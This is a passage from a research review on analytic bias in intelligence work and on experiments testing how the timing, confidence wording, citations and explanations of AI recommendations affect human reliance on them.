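By 2023, critics from cognitive science had argued that nobody had shown that structured techniques reduce bias, and that some might introduce new biases. One example is the neglect of base rates by ACH users in the British experiment. The director of the intelligence analysis program at Johns Hopkins University, a former CIA analyst, responded that the debate was too narrow. He argued that intelligence products are valuable mainly for their insight, and that agencies need to learn how techniques help generate it. He reported that practitioners often find the techniques useful but doubt that they can replace expertise and intuition.

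This shift in attention matters because an analyst who realizes that the shipping notice might be a bluff contributes something that adjusting probabilities could not. RAND's finding that products that used structured techniques covered more outcomes fits this view, but it is only weak evidence for the reasons already given.

Insight is even harder to measure than bias, so if a technique produces no gain in accuracy, a defender can always say that it helped in some other way. Researchers could test this claim by hiding a plausible but unobvious explanation in a case file and counting how many analysts find it with and without the technique. The German reviewer went further and urged the intelligence community to give up its "antiempiricism," work with researchers more often and teach quantitative methods to students of intelligence.

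### How often analysts use the techniques

In a survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, Coulthart found that one in three never used structured techniques. Use was more strongly related to training (Cramér's V of 0.41, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one) than to whether analysts thought the techniques were valuable (0.23). The survey does not show that training causes use, because analysts who like the techniques may also seek out more training.

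It found no significant relation between time pressure and use of the techniques. This is surprising, because nearly all of RAND's interviewees said that many analysts consider the techniques too time-consuming, especially for short deadlines. Perhaps analysts who call a technique too slow sometimes mean that it isn't worth the time. If so, evidence that a technique works would increase adoption more than longer deadlines would.

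Agencies and their advisers have not abandoned structured techniques. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues that combining them more closely with forecasting methods would improve judgments about the future. Forecasts would at least let agencies score the results. But any procedure for handling machine recommendations will have the same problem as these techniques, which is that analysts can choose not to follow it. Software that asks for the analyst's estimate before it shows the machine's does not depend on the analyst remembering to follow a handbook.

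### Training against bias

Debiasing training is meant to change the analyst's habits of thought instead of adding a procedure to each task. IARPA funded the best-known attempt through its Sirius program, which developed educational video games. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested two of these games against two instructional videos. Each game and video covered a set of three biases, and the second set included anchoring.

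The anchoring game took about an hour. Players investigated a criminal case and made decisions that revealed their biases. After each of three levels, they received definitions of the biases, feedback on their answers, advice on reducing each bias, and practice questions. Those who gave biased answers got more practice. The video lasted about half an hour and gave examples and advice but no personal feedback.

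The researchers tested participants before training, immediately afterward and again online. The online test came 8 weeks later for the first three biases in the table and 12 weeks later for the others. The figures are Cohen's d for the fall in bias since the first test.

| Bias | Game: at once → later | Video: at once → later |
|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than one's peers) | 0.98 → 0.89 | 0.49 → 0.49 |
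| Fundamental attribution error (explaining behavior by character, not situation) | 1.12 → 0.72 | 0.38 → 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 → 0.58 | 0.38 → 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.66 |
| Projection (assuming others think as one does) | 1.11 → 0.54 | 0.49 → 0.14 |
| Representativeness (judging probability by resemblance) | 1.51 → 1.05 | 1.80 → 1.09 |

The effect on anchoring was moderate to large and had faded little after three months. The game was no better than the video, so feedback and practice appear to have added nothing for this bias. They helped with most of the other biases. People who watched the videos were nonetheless better at identifying biases immediately afterward, so identifying a bias is evidently different from avoiding it.

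These results are more encouraging than Heuer's warning that awareness does not cure anchoring, but they have several limits. The 238 participants were recruited in Pittsburgh and were not intelligence analysts, and 192 of them completed the later test. Everyone received either the game or the video, so there was no untrained group to show how much people improve by taking a similar test again. The researchers reduced that problem by using different questions each time. The anchoring questions also had low internal consistency, between 0.52 and 0.62 on a measure for which researchers usually want at least 0.7, so a person who improved on one kind of anchoring question may not have improved on another.

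The experiment also did not test machine recommendations. Someone who scores lower on an anchoring test may still be unable to tell useful advice from an arbitrary number.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) later tested for effects outside the laboratory, but only for the game that covers confirmation bias. Business students in Paris played the game. They also solved a case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, in an ordinary class where no one mentioned the game. In the case, each student led a racing team and had to decide whether to race or withdraw. The story and the payoffs favored racing, but two graphs, read together, showed that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

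Among students who had played the game, 59 percent chose to race, compared with 72 percent of those who had not yet played it. This is a relative reduction of 19 percent, although the paper reports 29 percent. Students trained six to seven weeks earlier did not differ significantly from those trained within the previous 11 days. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing but not significantly more against it.

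Students picked their own training sessions, so assignment to groups was not random. Those who trained before the case scored higher on a test of reflective thinking, but the effect remained after adjustment for that score, grades and other differences. Among the 50 students who trained within a day of the case, before or after, the gap was larger, at 50 percent versus 86 percent. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, but PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* rightly notes that the finding comes from a single field experiment and needs replication.

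The case also had only one right answer, which was to reject the option that the story favored. Training that only made students more suspicious of the obvious choice would have produced the same result. To distinguish better judgment from general suspicion, researchers would need a second case in which the obvious choice was correct. Similarly, if every practice case used to train analysts on AI contains a wrong machine recommendation, analysts can earn perfect scores by rejecting them all, and may then reject good recommendations at work.

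## Experiments on when the machine's answer is shown

Besides training analysts to resist an answer that is already on their screens, an agency can change when the answer appears. Researchers have tested four workflows, which the table illustrates using the example of whether Country X will test a missile.

| Workflow | What the analyst does |
|---|---|
| Machine first | Sees "70 percent" alongside the reports |
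| Judgment first | Reads the reports, records 40 percent, then sees the machine's 70 and may revise |
| Machine on request | Reads the reports and sees the machine's answer only after clicking for it |
| Machine after a delay | Reads the reports while the software withholds its answer for a fixed time |

### One experiment with all four workflows

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared all four in *To Trust or to Think*. They regarded the last three as cognitive forcing designs, which push people to think before they accept advice. The 199 people in their analysis looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75 percent of the time and explained every suggestion. In the delay workflow, people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

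| | No AI | Machine first | The three forcing workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still did much worse on the questions where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. It did not raise overall accuracy. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right.

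The three forcing workflows did not differ significantly from one another. A 30-second wait may therefore work as well as a recorded estimate, although the groups were too small to rule out modest differences.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into two halves by how much they enjoy effortful thinking (their "need for cognition"). When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both halves find the right ingredient, but only the half who enjoy such thinking became significantly better at the whole task, which included finding the best replacement. They got 11 percent of these questions fully right with forcing and 2 percent without it. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than seeing the answer at once, while the other half showed no such preference. Intelligence analysts probably enjoy hard thinking more than most people do, so they may benefit from forcing but dislike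 it.

### Recording a judgment first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested two of the workflows on professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored at least 60 percent. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the X-ray, and the other eight saw it after recording a provisional diagnosis.

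The machine-first group reported 71 percent of the findings that the AI flagged, and the judgment-first group reported 65 percent. Part of this difference looks like anchoring rather than learning. A finding that scores 61 percent is hardly better supported than one that scores 59, but only the first gets a flag. The radiologists could see the score, so the flag gave them almost no extra information. Yet at the flagging threshold, the chance that a radiologist reported the finding jumped by 24 percentage points in the machine-first group and by 11 in the judgment-first group.

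The two groups reported nearly the same share of the flagged findings that needed immediate care (67 and 65 percent), perhaps because the radiologists looked harder at those. The researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing their results, so it needs confirmation.

Timing barely affected overall accuracy, which was 91 percent in the machine-first group and 90 percent in the judgment-first group. The AI alone was 94 percent accurate. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, the judgment-first group's accuracy was 2 points lower when the AI was right and 4 points higher when it was wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, judging first would improve accuracy only where the machine was wrong more than a third of the time. With 19 participants, however, both differences are very uncertain.

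*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, in which seventy American doctors worked through written cases with an assistant built on the language model GPT-4. One group could use the assistant from the start. The other group recorded their own answers first, then pasted them into the assistant, which listed points of agreement and disagreement.

The doctors who gave their own judgment first scored 75 percent before they saw the AI's analysis and 82 percent afterward. The doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, which was not significantly higher, but they did score significantly higher, by 9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87 percent in the main analysis, so the doctors had more to gain from following it than from resisting it. The result could be different on questions where the machine is less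 reliable than the analyst.

In the trial, the researchers told the assistant to analyze each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. An analyst who types "I think 40 percent" into a prompt may likewise get back a figure closer to 40 and mistake it for independent support. The system should therefore produce its estimate before it receives the analyst's.

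Two experiments from 2026 also varied the order. In *Bias by Necessity*, 312 people saw an anchor either before or after the information they needed for an estimate. The anchor had less influence when it came last. On average, those estimates covered 68 percent of the distance from the anchor to the true value, compared with 51 percent when the anchor came first.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) tested for a longer-term benefit. Some of its 552 American participants practiced checking health claims with an AI that gave its answer first, and others with one that gave the evidence first. About eight days later, those who returned judged new claims without an AI answer. The evidence-first group did no better, and if anything slightly worse. The AI's answers were always correct, so the experiment did not test whether seeing evidence first helps people reject wrong ones.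 The groups also differed in whether they committed to an initial answer and in the feedback they saw.

### More time with the answer on the screen

Rastogi and colleagues showed the machine's answer immediately and varied how long people had to consider it. In their first experiment, 47 online participants predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They practiced on 15 cases and learned that the AI had been right in 85 percent of them. They then had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each of 36 new cases and could not move on early. In eight of these, the researchers replaced a correct AI prediction with the wrong one.

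People rejected 48 percent of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10 percent of the time, however long they had. Extra time seems to have helped them spot errors without making them more suspicious of the AI in general.

In the second experiment, with 479 people, the researchers allotted more of the limited time to cases where the AI was most likely to be wrong. Some participants had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. One group of them also saw a label that gave the AI's confidence as "low" or "high." Two comparison groups had the same average time per case, but one had equal time for every case and the other had time assigned at random. A third comparison group worked without the AI.

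Overall accuracy was 61 or 62 percent in all five groups. The differences appeared when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low:

| Group | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low |
|---|---|
| No AI | 62% |
| Equal time for every case | 36% |
| Random time | 36% |
| Time allotted by the AI's confidence | 38% |
| The same, with a confidence label | 44% |

Even the best version recovered less than a third of the accuracy that people lost by seeing the wrong answer. No group saw the label with equal time for every case, so the label alone may have produced the improvement. Without the label, people who got more time on low-confidence cases agreed less with the AI even when its confidence was high. They may have concluded from the long pauses that the AI was often wrong.

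An agency could copy this scheme only if the machine's confidence tracked its accuracy on geopolitical questions. Analysts also work for hours or days rather than seconds, and nobody knows whether an extra afternoon with a case file would have the same effect as an extra 15 seconds on a simple prediction.

### Answers on request

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) found that offering the answer only on request gave little protection, even though people had to choose to see it. The two Wharton School researchers gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A chatbot running on GPT-4o was available beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation either way.

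In the first of three experiments, people without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71 percent when it was set to be right and 32 percent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 80 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender," meaning that people adopt an AI's output with little scrutiny.

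The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, since many people would have chosen the tempting answer on their own. The fall from 46 to 32 percent is a better measure. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit per puzzle reduced accuracy but did not make people consult the chatbot more or follow its wrong answers more often. The third experiment tested whether payment and feedback would make people check more carefully. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

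| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 20% | 42% |
| Adopted its answer when it was right | 88% | 92% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 31% | 46% |
| Solved a puzzle without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |

The first two rows count only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. They show that people became better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Still, people adopted more than half of the wrong answers they saw, and with a faulty chatbot they scored well below the 64 percent they achieved alone.

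Shaw and Nave did not test payment and feedback separately. Tversky and Kahneman found that payment for accuracy did not reduce anchoring, so feedback may explain most of the result. If so, agencies will find the result hard to reproduce, because they can seldom tell an analyst the right answer within months, let alone seconds. Practice on old cases with known outcomes is the closest substitute.

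### Pathologists who had already given an estimate

Supporters of judgment-first workflows hope that analysts who have already committed to a view will not anchor on the machine's. *Stuck on Suggestions* partly tests this. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, this time with an AI's figure on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a 10-second time limit. The AI, a working system, was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

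The experts gave the AI's figure an average weight of 0.51. To calculate each weight, the researchers divided the distance the expert moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining gap between the final estimate and the AI's figure. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores whether the expert moved toward the AI's figure or away from it. An analyst who starts at 40 percent, sees an AI figure of 70 and moves to 20 has a weight of −0.67 on the usual formula and 0.29 on this one. A regression that accounted for direction gave similar results, with a weight of 0.44 on the AI's figure and 0.55 on the expert's earlier estimate.

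Both numbers measure more than anchoring. Experts who examine an image twice often give two different answers, and a better second answer will tend to be closer to an accurate AI's figure even if the expert ignores the AI. No group repeated the task without the AI, so the study cannot separate these changes from the AI's influence. Also, if the AI and the expert were equally accurate, giving the AI's answer a weight near 0.5 would be about right.

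With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The results were less favorable around 25 percent, the level of tumor cells that a common DNA test requires. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts moved to the AI's side of that threshold, going from right to wrong in 38 and from wrong to right in 29. Intelligence analysts face similar thresholds, such as the 55 percent at which "likely" begins on the American scale.

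Time pressure, experience and confidence all had some relation to how much weight the experts gave the AI:

- **Time pressure.** The average weight was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it. The AI led experts from a right answer to a wrong one 19 times in each condition, but their average error in those cases was 28 points under time pressure and 19 without it.
- **Experience.** The researchers' model implies that experts with more than 15 years' experience gave the AI about 0.18 less weight than those with under five. Only two participants were in the least experienced group. Relying less on the AI also means losing some of its good advice.
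- **Confidence.** Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less. Those who were more confident in their aided estimates had relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with a machine is reassuring.

These results suggest that committing to an estimate first does not remove anchoring altogether. The experts had all recorded independent estimates, and the AI still appeared to influence them, even when its figure was less accurate than their own. But they had probably forgotten many of those estimates after two weeks, and in the second round they saw the AI's figure before they answered. The second round was therefore a machine-first workflow, although the researchers had the experts' earlier estimates. An analyst who records 40 percent and sees the machine's 70 a minute later may hold to the 40 more firmly than these experts held to their estimates.

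### What each workflow costs in time

| Workflow | Time added to each case |
|---|---|
| Machine first | None |
| Judgment first | None that Fogliato and colleagues could detect, with an average of about 190 seconds per X-ray in both groups; about one minute on a case of ten to eleven minutes in the trial by Everett and colleagues |
| Machine on request | A click and the time to read the answer, if the analyst asks for it |
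| Machine after a delay | Up to the length of the delay, which was 30 seconds for Buçinca and colleagues |

The one-minute difference among the doctors was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to about a minute and a half and became significant.

Judging before seeing the machine's answer can feel slower than it is. The radiologists who judged first rated the AI's help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 among those who saw its answer first, although the two groups took about equally long. Those who judged first also found the AI useful on fewer images.

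These figures apply only when people examine the evidence themselves in every workflow. If an agency buys a system so that analysts can read one summary instead of 300 reports, a judgment-first workflow eliminates most of the time saved, because analysts spend hours on the reports in addition to the minute it takes to record an estimate.

### When the first judgment becomes the anchor

Analysts may anchor on their own recorded judgments and so reject good advice. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) models several workflows but includes anchoring only for people who see the AI's answer before they judge, so it leaves out this risk. One of its workflows, in which people consult the AI only if they are unsure of their own answer, may increase the risk, since analysts who are confident and wrong would never see the machine's answer.

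The radiologists provide the best evidence for this concern. Those who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's output. They revised about 5 percent of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate. They often spent little time on its output. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent in the machine-first group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, and cite earlier research in which people found it hard to reverse their decisions.

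The doctors were much more willing to revise than the radiologists. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. This may be because, after making a first judgment, the doctors read a written comparison of their answers with the AI's and then had to revise or confirm their own. The radiologists saw scores and flags for 33 findings and could move on without doing either.

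A judgment-first system for analysts could copy the doctors' procedure. After revealing the 70 percent estimate, it would show which reports account for the 30-point gap and ask the analyst to explain keeping or changing the 40 percent estimate. Neither study tested this step separately, so agencies should test it before they require it.

Even if an analyst who judges first doesn't change the estimate after seeing the machine's answer, the agency still has two separate estimates and can average them or investigate why they differ. Estimates made with the machine's answer in view are less independent. The radiologists who saw the AI's output first agreed with one another somewhat more than those who judged first.

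## Experiments on what the machine's answer contains: confidence, sources, explanations and alternatives

Most machine answers include a likelihood, a statement of confidence, links to sources and an explanation, and a few also list alternatives. Ideally, each element would help analysts rely on right answers and reject wrong ones, rather than raise or lower their trust in all answers.

### Likelihood in words and numbers

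People disagree about what probability words mean, and practice doesn't seem to reduce the disagreement. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely ?* (2022) recounts an early survey by Sherman Kent, a founder of CIA analysis, in which 23 intelligence officers attached different numbers to words common in intelligence reports. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) draws on several later surveys, including one from 1967 in which "likely" averaged 72 percent and one from 1982 in which the middle half of the answers ran from 55 to 85 percent. A reader at the top of that range takes "likely" to mean what the American scale calls "very likely." *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) found similar disagreement in Dutch and concluded that people who regularly state probabilities agree no better than others.

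Official scales are meant to standardize what probability words mean, but readers need to see the numbers next to the words. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) gave people in 24 countries sentences from climate reports that use a fixed scale. Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the scale prescribes, but their interpretations were closer to the scale when the sentence included the numerical range.

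Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the ICD 203 scale on 924 participants in *Verbal probabilities*. Some saw the range in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)." Others could click for the full table or hover over a term to see its range, and a control group got no guidance. Readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 66 percent of the time with the brackets and 32 percent in the control group. The clickable table and hover text made no substantial difference, so a scale printed on a report's inside cover probably does little for a hurried minister.

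Even with the brackets, about a third of interpretations fell outside the official range. A plain number leaves less room for error. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with more than a thousand people, in which agreement with the scale was poorest when people saw words alone.

The wording of a probability also affects what people decide to do. Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The directionality of verbal probability expressions*, described a medical treatment as having "some possibility" of helping or as "quite uncertain" to help. People gave the two phrases similar numerical values but recommended the treatment far more often after the first. The same 35 percent estimate could therefore push analysts in opposite directions, depending on whether the machine writes "there is some possibility of a test" or "a test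 is quite uncertain."

Janiszewski and Uy (2008), in *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, found that people adjusted less from a precise figure than from a round one. Showing analysts "71.4 percent" may therefore anchor them more than showing "about 70," though the extra digit adds no information about Country X.

Language models add another step at which probability words must be interpreted. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 probability expressions into numbers, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but gave most of them somewhat higher values. The gap was largest for "possible," which averaged about 51 percent among the models and 37 percent among people. The human average for "possible"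 is misleading because some people put the word near zero and others near 50 percent.

The researchers also had each model choose a word for a random number, then asked it separately what number that word meant. The most advanced models usually gave a number close to the original. A few models' answers were statistically no better than chance.

A worse problem can arise when a machine summarizes someone else's forecast. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same probability word a higher number when it described a statement the models treated as true. People did this too, but much less. Suppose a foreign liaison service reports that a test is "unlikely," but the machine's other evidence suggests one will happen. The machine may then interpret "unlikely" as 40 percent when the service meant 20. The summary would make the report and the other evidence seem to agree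 more than they do. Quoting the original word in the summary would let the analyst catch this.

### Statements of confidence

A language model can produce a probability for its own answer, but users normally see only its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well that prose conveys the model's confidence. They showed 301 Americans questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all far less capable than today's models. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

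This comparison of people with models measures how often each was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time, compared with only 59 or 60 percent for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

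In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure," "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure." Readers trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates of the model's accuracy were closer to the truth.

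This was a simulation, since no participant used a system whose caveats were consistently meaningful. Over weeks, analysts might learn to rely on such caveats more than these participants did, or stop noticing them. The matched wording also didn't make people's own answers more accurate. Participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time on the multiple-choice questions. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. People can learn from a warning that an answer is doubtful, but not which answer is right. The missile analyst is better placed because an analyst who sees "I am not sure" can go back to the reports.

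In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) similarly found that showing people an AI's confidence in each case helped them trust it at the right times but did not improve their decisions. The researchers suggest that, for decisions to improve, people also need knowledge that the AI lacks.

Expressing doubt in the machine's answer can also improve people's accuracy. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, people agreed with them less and were right more often, apparently because fewer people followed wrong answers, though many still did. Intelligence agencies write in an impersonal style, but impersonal wording such as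 "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

All of this depends on doubt being expressed about the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Putting the same "AI can make mistakes" notice under every answer cannot help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in themselves drifted toward the confidence an AI displayed, and that the effect could persist after the AI was no longer involved. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct reduced the effect, but intelligence analysts rarely get such feedback. An analyst who regularly works with an AI that displays high confidence might therefore report "moderate confidence" when the evidence supports only "low", even if their estimate of the likelihood stays the same.

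### What a missing caveat is worth

If a machine expresses doubt in one answer but not in the next, an analyst may assume that the second is reliable. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often the machine guesses when it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions from several fields. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and defines the hallucination rate as the share that the model answered wrongly, rather than declining to answer or answering only in part.

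Leading models in fall 2026 guessed at very different rates. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59 percent of the time at its maximum effort setting and GPT-6.2 Sol 55 percent. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 percent and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent on its high setting. Gemini 4 Argon guessed 4 percent of the time.

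Suppose an analyst asks each model 100 questions. Each model knows the answers to 70, answers some of the other 30 wrongly without a caveat, and flags the rest.

| Guessing rate | Answers without a caveat | Wrong answers among them | Chance that an answer without a caveat is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 88 | 18 | 80% |
| 50% | 85 | 15 | 82% |
| 11% | 73 | 3 | 95% |
| 4% | 71 | 1 | 98% |

Before reading the answer, the analyst should put its chance of being right at 70 percent. The absence of a caveat raises that by only 10 points for the model in the first row, but by 28 for the model in the last. An analyst who doesn't know which model produced the text, or what its rate is, can learn almost nothing from the absence of a caveat.

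Even the name of the model isn't enough. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed 4 percent of the time on its medium setting, well below its rate on the high one, so a technician who changes the effort setting may also change what a missing caveat means. New versions can change it too. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. (The company removed the easiest questions from the test in October, so that 51 percent is not comparable with the 59 above.)

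A model can have a low rate without knowing much. One that declined every question would score zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate that Artificial Analysis lists, at 8 percent. The test also covers facts that somebody already knows, so it is much better evidence of whether a machine will invent the date of Country X's last launch than of whether its 70 percent estimate for the next one is sound. To assess forecasts, an agency would have to measure the machine's calibration on many of the agency's own questions.

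### Citations

Readers could make up for a missing caveat by checking the sources, but few people open them in everyday use. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. Participants clicked on a link inside the AI summary in about 1 percent of their visits to pages with a summary. The rate at an intelligence agency should be much higher, because analysts have a professional duty to check sources and most Google searches are trivial, but nobody has published that figure.

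Citations can increase readers' trust in an answer even when readers don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

In a larger experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested 308 people on factual questions, using AI answers with or without sources. People followed wrong answers less often when sources were included. This is compatible with the earlier result because Ding and colleagues measured how much people said they trusted an answer, while Kim and Vaughan's team measured whether they adopted it. A list of sources can make a system look more reliable and still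 help careful readers reject a particular answer.

Anything that makes checking easier should strengthen the second effect. A screen could show the sentence from the intercept beside the claim it supports, so the analyst can compare the two without opening a file. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) gives some support for showing the evidence. Eighty people judged whether claims were true, with help from retrieved passages or a language model's explanation. People worked faster with the explanations and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. Giving people both was no better than giving them the passages alone.

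An agency could also keep a log of which citations analysts open. If analysts approve 200 drafts in a month and open the sources for only 12, managers would know that analysts rarely use the links to check drafts.

### When explanations help and when they only persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations let people catch an AI's mistakes, as designers had hoped. Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They did better with the AI than without it. Adding explanations brought no further gain and made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

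Later studies with language models had similar results. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to follow the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone made explanations more persuasive. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Yet they were no better at telling right answers from wrong with a long explanation (54 percent on the measure described above) than with the bare statement (57 percent).

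Explanations did help in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's advice. The explanation could be a path drawn on the maze, which people could follow by eye to check it. When the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check, people followed fewer wrong suggestions. When the explanation was hard to understand, the benefit shrank or disappeared. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

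Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If checking the explanation is much less work than solving the problem, people will check. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2024) make the related argument that explanations rarely improve joint performance unless they let a person verify the answer.

The two lines of research are therefore consistent. Errors are easy to see in a path drawn through a maze, but finding them in a paragraph on a logic question means working through the argument. Most intelligence explanations are closer to the paragraph. To verify that "the activity resembles preparations for earlier tests," an analyst would need days and the files on every earlier test. Verifying that "the engineers' leave ends before the shipping notice takes effect" takes a minute, because the analyst only has to compare two dates.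 A machine could put the claims that are quick to check first and label the others as interpretation.

Inconsistencies give readers another way to catch errors. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This protection will probably weaken as models improve, because their explanations of wrong answers will contain fewer contradictions. It also helps little against deception, since a planted story can be consistent.

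### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed dropping the recommendation. He argues that ordinary explanations justify an answer the machine has already given, so the person can only accept or reject it. In his alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, the person chooses which hypotheses to examine and the machine supplies evidence for and against each. This resembles ACH without the counting rule, with the machine filling in the matrix.

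Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) later tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI*. They had people estimate the price range of houses with one of three kinds of help: a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or evidence for and against whichever price range they wanted to consider. The third group made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but missed slightly more good answers than the group that received recommendations.

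Showing an explanation without a recommendation can also help people learn. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments in which people made choices about nutrition with a simulated AI. People who saw a recommendation and an explanation chose better than people with no help but learned nothing, even when they had made their own choice first. People who saw only the explanation, and had to work out the answer, both chose better and learned. This matters to an agency that wants its junior analysts to become senior analysts.

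In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people were also misled less often by the model's errors when it explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. They still did not do significantly better than with retrieved passages alone.

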